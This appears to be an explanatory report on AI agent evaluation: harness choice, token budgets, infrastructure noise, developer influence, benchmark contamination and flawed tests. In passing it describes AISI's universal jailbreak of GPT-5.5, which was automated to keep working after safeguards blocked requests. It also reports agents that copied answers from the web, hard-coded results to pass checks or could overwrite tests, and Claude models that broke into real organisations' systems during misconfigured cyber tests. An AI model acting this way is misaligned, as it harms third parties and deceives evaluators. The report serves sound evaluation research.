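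It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attacker who can afford to fail many times may not mind a low success rate. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost an average of about $10 each. At that price, an agent that succeeds in 5% of its runs costs about $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

Developers are well placed to help with the setup because they know which tools and prompts they used in training, whereas an outside evaluator may have only a few weeks to learn what works. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which this knowledge would have mattered. In one, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In another, models trained on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower when moved to a different one. An evaluator who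 connected a harness incompletely, or used a different harness from the one a model was trained on, could unknowingly publish a badly wrong score.

Some of the advice is also easy to check. Any evaluator can run a few tasks with and without compaction and large budgets, neither of which requires an OpenAI product. AISI was already using both before OpenAI published its playbook.

### Why a developer's advice can mislead

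A developer benefits from a high score when it advertises a coding agent and from a low score when a government asks whether the model is dangerous. Its advice on the same harness could therefore help or hurt the developer, depending on the test.

OpenAI's public advice mostly raises scores. In tests of dangerous abilities, higher scores make the company's models look less safe, which is a reason to take the advice seriously. In comparisons of commercial products, higher scores serve the company's interest. OpenAI also sends evaluators more specific guidance on getting the best from its models, which it does not include in the playbook. A developer could put more effort into this guidance for tests that make its model look good than for tests that might delay a release. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but an evaluator who relied only on the developer's guidance would have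 trouble noticing.

OpenAI recommends strong attacks when evaluators test safeguards, even though a strong test makes the company look worse. Its example is AISI's test of GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to build a harness that applied the method throughout a long conversation and kept using it after the safeguards blocked a request. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests in the test.

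But OpenAI had supplied those requests. It also warns that a test with too large a budget could exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is. This is true, because few attackers have unlimited money, but the warning also gives a developer a ready objection to any result it dislikes. Before the test starts, the evaluator should therefore decide and record what resources a realistic attacker would have.

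### Codex as a common floor

OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' abilities to use Codex as a "common floor" by running at least a baseline in it, because users are likely to rely on that interface. It separately suggests Codex CLI, the open-source command-line version, as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents.

OpenAI's request is reasonable for tests of its own models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex* puts Codex's users at 10 million a month, so a test in Codex resembles what many people do. Because Codex CLI's code is public, a second team can install the same version. Evaluators need to record which version they used, since popular harnesses average more than two releases a day, according to a finding cited by Liu and Han.

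A baseline in Codex may still understate the best a model can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own harness, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies choose between them. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of bootstrap samples. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and in the much simpler ReAct. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

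METR suggests that these products do no better because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user.

Newer models have given similar results. On the 274 general tasks in *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex, 71.6 in Claude Code and 73.1 in OpenClaw. Codex ranked sixth of seven harnesses for OpenAI's own flagship. Most of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, but an evaluator who wants the best achievable performance should try more than Codex.

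Codex has a more serious weakness as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that involve several languages. These are the scores, out of 1, of three of the models:

| Model | Developer | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.923 | 0.698 |
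| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.815 | 0.808 |

Opus 4.8 ranks first of the three models in Claude Code and last in Codex. GPT-5.5 ranks last in Claude Code and scores almost the same in Codex, so it overtakes Opus 4.8 there because Opus 4.8 does much worse. GLM-5.2 did better in Codex than in any other harness, so Codex doesn't put every rival at a disadvantage. Each score is the best of three runs, so small differences mean little, but a drop of more than 0.2 is hard to explain by chance.

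In *Harness-Bench*, a Kimi model scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw on 26 tasks that involve images or other media. This is an extreme case and may come from poor compatibility. If evaluators adopted Codex as the standard for comparisons, other companies would have to adapt their models to an OpenAI product or accept similarly low scores. Choosing Claude Code would give Anthropic the same advantage.

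### Ways to limit the developer's influence

**Evaluators should report results from a fixed harness and a tuned one side by side.** *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes close to this on long research tasks. It compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode, an open-source one. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness. GPT-5.5's average score over three runs rose by 0.019 when it moved from Claude Code to Codex, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved to its developer's harness. When rankings agree across harnesses, readers have less reason to worry about who chose the harness. If the rankings disagree, as they did for Li and colleagues, the evaluator should report both and not name an overall winner.

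*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts either using one harness for all models or testing every model in several. It argues that, among leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while switching Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

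However, most such comparisons rest on single runs, and Liu and Han give good reason to doubt that the effect is usually so large. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and reran the same combinations. On 45 hard software tasks, changing the harness typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set, the average score of four models differed by only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

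There were exceptions. OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with one model and 9 points behind it with another. An evaluator can't know whether a new model will be an exception, so a side-by-side test is still worthwhile. The test needs repeated runs and many tasks. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

**Evaluators could spend equal effort on every model.** They could allow the same number of staff hours and the same practice tasks for tuning the harness to each model, ask each developer the same questions, and then freeze every harness before the real test. This would stop a company with a large support team from getting much more attention than a small company. Equal hours don't guarantee equally good setups, because an hour spent on a model with detailed instructions will probably achieve more than an hour spent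 on one without any. Evaluators also have to decide whether connecting a harness to the benchmark counts as tuning. The earlier example of 19.1% and 73.4% suggests that this connection work should come first, with no fixed limit on hours, because a broken connection makes any comparison meaningless.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same wide range of budgets, because newer models often gain more from extra tokens. Giving every model a single small budget could hide most of the newer models' advantage.

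AISI sometimes accepts an underestimate of models' abilities on purpose. For the time horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in a simple harness, and said that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It used up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, where it wanted to see how far the models could get.

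**Evaluators should be able to do their own elicitation.** *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's harness was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so METR's chart missed much of the progress that users saw. The best answer to this is METR's comparison of its harness with those two. A METR researcher read transcripts of tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's harness, found that the scorer was rejecting some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. The researcher then tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

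This kind of work lets an evaluator check a developer's advice rather than trust it, but it can't rule out a better setup that nobody has tried. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better, and thought its own integration with both products was still a little rough.

OpenAI's advice to evaluators should be published, and METR has set a partial precedent. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that its assessment relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities. In a note on independence, it added that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish. Readers know that OpenAI had some influence, but not how much it affected the result.

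In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report their elicitation methods, but it doesn't ask them to say who suggested those methods. Evaluators could add the text of any advice they received, mark which parts they followed and explain why they rejected the rest. If some of the advice is confidential, they could at least name the settings it changed. A second team would need those details to rebuild the setup. To measure the advice's effect, evaluators could run a random sample of tasks several times with the recommended setup and several times with their own, and publish both scores.

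## The same agent tests run by different teams

A second team can copy a test's tasks, harness and budget and still get a different score, because its machines, software versions and access to the model may differ. Researchers at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to remove as many of these differences as they could. Government AI institutes have tested the same models together to find where their methods differ.

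### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. HAL's software spreads them over hundreds of virtual machines, so an evaluation takes hours instead of weeks. Earlier results were rarely comparable, since researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

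The Princeton team chose the benchmarks and harnesses itself. OpenAI gave it free model credits, and foundations and the university provided the funding. The team publishes its software and all its transcripts, which it encrypts, presumably to keep the answers out of training data. HAL's page for *CORE-Bench Hard* has instructions for decrypting them.

Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On a web-browsing test, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in a harness called SeeAct, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another harness, Browser-Use, and their scores were within two points of each other. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, so here too the choice of harness could favour one company.

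The team also had a language model search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for shortcuts and errors, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents had found the answer online instead of working it out. Other agents wrote plausible results straight into their code to pass the checks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, but the score alone doesn't show which ones.

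Reading transcripts also exposed a fault that rerunning the test would have missed. The official software for τ-bench, the customer-service test, includes a ready-made agent whose instructions contain worked examples, and some of these were actual test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw the results out. Another team using the same agent would have got similar scores, which would have made the invalid results look sound.

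### How Claude Code changed the CORE-Bench results

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. HAL first reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a harness designed for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking this and confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

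| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so its 9-point drop is four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which is much harder to attribute to chance. It also cost less in Claude Code ($87) than in CORE-Agent ($169), according to HAL's results pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

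The team doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. The team designed HAL on the assumption that one harness would work about equally well for all models, and is now reconsidering that.

Carlini also found errors in the scoring. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. By the usual formula, results of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 give a range of about 0.76 to 0.86. But if all three runs give 0.8123, the range shrinks to that single number, and the scorer rejects a correct answer that differs in the tenth decimal place. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions.

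The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. That score isn't comparable with the others in the table, which come from the uncorrected scorer. Few of these errors had mattered when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because those agents seldom got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

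A team that reran HAL's original package would probably have got about 42% again. The result was reproducible but greatly understated what the model could do, which became clear only when an employee of the developer used a different harness, the developer's own product. HAL's published software and transcripts made this criticism possible, and it is credible because the Princeton team did its own check.

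### Joint tests by government institutes

The clearest comparison between teams comes from a small pilot in 2024, which used questions and answers instead of agents. Institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same openly released model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after joint debugging | Reading comprehension |
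| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to token limits and to the way each program picked the final answer out of the model's text. After they corrected both, the scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading test, and the US team spent extra time improving its own. The standard deviation across the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins of 0.3 and 0.4 that the US and UK teams reported for their own results. This standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from three teams.

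The network's joint test of agents was much larger. It published a summary in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the full account. The US did not take part, though the exercise used its version of one benchmark. The participants divided the work:

| | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | Singapore | UK |
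| Ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office |
| Other work | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and graded transcripts | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse results |
| Models tested as agents | One closed, one openly released | Two openly released |
| Held constant | A simple harness, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Temperature 0.7, ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens, command-line and Python tools |

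Because of this division, the exercise shows more about how settings affect a score than about how institutes differ. It also identifies the models only by letter, so outsiders can't rerun the tests on them.

In the tests on leaks and fraud, grading caused much of the disagreement. An agent might have to refuse a request to steal money, or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Two language models graded the transcripts alongside people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average disagreement with the human graders was about 23% and 28%, and that the models were more lenient for most languages. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether it was acceptable for an agent to send a doctor personal data without anonymising it.

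The teams reported different summary figures even for the same runs. The Canadian team gives the closed model a pass rate of 57.1% in English, while the French team gives 60%. The difference may come from how each team counted runs that graders marked as impossible to assess. If eight of the 156 runs were marked this way, 89 passes would be 57.1% of all runs and 60.1% of the runs that could be assessed.

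In the cybersecurity tests, the choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, than on the 79 exercises in InterCode. Removing a single tool had no significant effect on success, because the agents worked around the loss. But removing the Python tool multiplied token use on InterCode by 13 for one model and 120 for the other, so scores might well have fallen under a tighter token budget.

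The findings on temperature contradict each other, which shows why others need access to the data. According to the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both state the reverse. The analysis is more likely to be right, because a separate section of it reports that Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

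Faults in the environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode runs and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the agent had to download a file that anyone could open in a normal browser, but both models failed all ten runs because the test machine couldn't reach the website. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten runs. The percentages are approximate because a keyword search will raise some false alarms and miss some faults.

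The participants recommended trying out settings on a few tasks before the full test, setting the token limit high enough that more tokens no longer help, and checking that every task can be solved in the environment provided. They also wanted graders to agree in advance on how to handle ambiguous cases. Doubling the token limit to 5 million had added almost no successes, but the participants warned that stronger models might behave differently, and AISI's later work on budgets confirmed this.

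Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller, later round in which Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive data during multi-step work. Meanwhile, the wider network has turned to writing guidance.

### Memory limits and time limits

Anthropic's scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match those on the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the difference to how the company's machines enforced limits on memory and processing power.

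Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any run that went above it, even for a moment. If a task's recommendation is 2 gigabytes and the agent briefly needs 2.3 while installing a program, Anthropic's system would end the run, while the leaderboard's more lenient system would let it continue.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model and harness on the same tasks under six settings. These are the results for three of them:

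| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate against the strictest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Increasing resources beyond that made the test easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but successes rose by almost 4, so more than half of the gain must have come from agents solving tasks by methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which exhausts a small machine's memory before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little. A tight limit therefore favours models that use less memory.

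On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising the limit fivefold added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Uncertainty from differing setups adds to the variation between identical runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

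Its remedy is to specify a guaranteed amount for each task and a higher ceiling at which the run stops. The two should be close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ significantly. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

Time limits can have a similar effect. If a run is limited to an hour and each call to the model takes 20 seconds, the agent gets at most 180 calls. If heavy traffic slows each call to 30 seconds, it gets at most 120. Anthropic has noticed success rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. Developers can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for their own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. A developer may therefore get a higher score than an outsider from the same model without having tuned anything. To reduce the effect, an evaluator can spread runs over several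 days or limit tokens instead of time.

### Packages, websites and model versions

The calendar library in the earlier example broke because a package it depended on had changed, and tests can break the same way. If each run installs the newest version of every package, a task that was solvable in March may be impossible in May. An evaluator can prevent this with a frozen image, a file that preserves the operating system, packages and task files. Publishing the image's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, lets another team confirm that it has an identical copy. The image should also contain any data the agent would otherwise download, or the test may lose tasks to dead links, as CORE-Bench did.

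Agent test environments take work to maintain. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the 23 missing tasks.

Live websites are harder to hold constant between tests. HAL's team points out that the same browsing task becomes harder as more sites add puzzles to keep out automated visitors. The evaluator can save the relevant pages and serve the agent those copies, but an agent that takes a sensible route the evaluator didn't expect may need a page that wasn't saved.

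Restricting web access can also change the result. Cursor, which sells AI coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the code's version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them widened from 12 points to 19. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

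The model itself can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name or telling users. Services that pass requests on to several providers may supply a version with weights rounded to save memory. Changes to a model's API can also break harnesses. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini.

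Evaluators should request a dated version of the model and record who supplied it and at what numerical precision. They can keep a copy of the weights if the model is openly released, but with a closed model they depend on the developer to keep the dated version unchanged and available. In that case, they could run the same few reference tasks at the start and end of the test, which might reveal a substitution if it changed the model's behaviour enough.

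Complete logs help when something has changed between teams' runs. They should include every request to the model, every reply and every tool result, along with the times, resource limits, software versions and image fingerprint. Even if the model has been withdrawn, another team can use the logs to rescore the original runs and look for the step at which its own runs began to differ. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot needed this kind of record to explain their mathematics scores.

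### Checking the environment before and during a run

In the joint exercise, a test machine lacked an internet connection that its task required. Anthropic has reported four incidents with the opposite fault. In cybersecurity tests built by the firm Irregular, Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026.

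In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The wording of a prompt does not affect network access. Another team that used the same prompt but properly sealed its machines would have run a different test, and the written description of the setup would not have shown the difference. The evaluator has to test the connection directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirming that the attempt fails.

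Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another. In two of the incidents, the models had first struggled to reach the simulated target. The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

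Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them with these practices in place. Anthropic had good safety reasons, but the episode shows that a developer can halt an outside evaluator's work and set conditions for restarting it.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring the run. Anthropic's first review missed a January 2026 incident, which the company found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The runs in the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a network monitor to detect an outside connection and stop the agent.

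## Coding benchmarks made or paid for by developers

A developer that helps build a benchmark can shape its results more than one that only advises on the harness. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified for their 60,000 runs. Academic researchers wrote the original benchmark, and OpenAI chose the 500 coding tasks in the Verified set.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), it has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django. The researchers built each task from a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the change that fixed it. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair.

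The scorer then runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. One set fails on the broken code and should pass after the agent's fix. The other already passes on the broken code and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't damaged anything else.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. But it found that some tasks were almost impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. One task gives the agent a report that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has no effect. To pass, the repaired code must issue a warning in the exact words the library's maintainers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. Such tasks made models look less capable, and so less risky, than they were.

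OpenAI hired 93 programmers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague reports and unfair tests, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems, and OpenAI rejected any task that even one of them rated 2 or higher on either. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, of which OpenAI kept 500. It included as many of the longer tasks as it could, but the programmers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

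GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Removing hard tasks can raise scores as well as removing faulty ones, so OpenAI also compared success rates on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Those rates rose too, which suggests that the screening removed faulty tasks. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's original team and published all the programmers' ratings, so outsiders can check how it chose the tasks.

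OpenAI and its rivals soon began routinely reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models. They usually measured these scores themselves. Willison welcomed new leaderboard results in February 2026 partly because the SWE-bench team, rather than the companies, had run the models.

### The 2026 audit

By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

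OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tests, which demand details that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests for a code checker called pylint look for a function named "get_annotation". The report never mentions that name, so a working repair that uses another one fails. |
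| Wide tests, which check things the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | A change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three. |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

Together, these faulty tasks make up 82 of the 138 audited, or 59.4%. The share for the whole benchmark is lower, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 418 tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would then score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, which left very little room to measure further improvement.

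Three programmers had approved each of these tasks in 2024, and any one of them could have rejected it. As with CORE-Bench, many faults are probably hard to see until a capable agent keeps failing the task.

### Tests that accept bad work

Because OpenAI started from tasks that o3 often failed, its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient. Suppose the tests for the calendar library include only events that start and end on the same day. A repair that garbles overnight events would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. That is about 26 tasks, enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

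Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. An environment that contains the answer breaks this condition, because an agent can finish without that ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The pylint test breaks this condition because it rejects working repairs.

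Their checklist turns these conditions into specific checks and adds a third group on how to report results. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. Some of the errors were very large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, the scorer checks only that the agent left the records unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
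| SWE-Lancer, freelance software work | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
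| WebArena, tasks on websites | The scorer accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and empty answers to some questions | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The tests for OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and replace the files without the password.

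Many of the checks take little effort. An evaluator can start each run clean, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and look for odd patterns in a pilot test. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. When an evaluator can't remove a fault, Zhu and colleagues recommend estimating how much it changes the score and publishing the estimate.

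They tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites that some of them had helped to build. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The scorer counted the attack as successful whenever that word appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run the command. This had inflated scores by 32.5%. However, a benchmark can satisfy nearly every item on the checklist and still be ruined by one fault, as SWE-Lancer was by its unprotected tests.

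### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task never clearly asks for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This shows that the model had learned about later versions of Django, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the benchmark, because a programmer who knows Django well might remember the same detail.

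OpenAI also ran a more direct test. For every task, it used GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 rounds to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the task, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach between rounds. One language model rated how much new detail each answer contained. Where the evidence looked strong, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

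For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task's wording. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the exact rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced.

This is good evidence that the training data for all three companies' models included some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many for each model. The results therefore can't show which company's scores gained most. GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible tasks, which account for 6.2 points of its score. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, and memorization may also have helped it on sound tasks.

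OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had an interest in doing so, since its rivals advertised their scores on the benchmark. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check that the pylint tests require a function the task description never mentions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

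OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models, it found far fewer traces of these tasks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But a model that hasn't memorised a fix may still find it during a run, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro.

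### How FrontierCode grades

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models. In June 2026 it introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. For the calendar library, maintainer acceptance is the stricter of the two claims an evaluator might want to test.

More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks in FrontierCode, spending over 40 hours on each. Every task has a weighted list of criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some are "blockers", which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. An agent that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so an agent that earns 15 of 20 possible points scores 75%.

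The scorer combines several methods:

- It runs hidden tests of whether the change works. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the names the agent chose.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't captured the problem.
- It checks that the agent changed only the files it needed to, and not too many lines.
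- A language model judges qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Adapting the tests deals with the fault in the pylint task, where a working repair failed because of a name, but a language model that changes a test too freely could let a wrong repair pass. To check the scorer, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether it is rejected. In Cognition's assessment of its own product, Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. They apply this figure in one place only to bad work that the scorer accepts, and in another to both accepted bad work and rejected good work.

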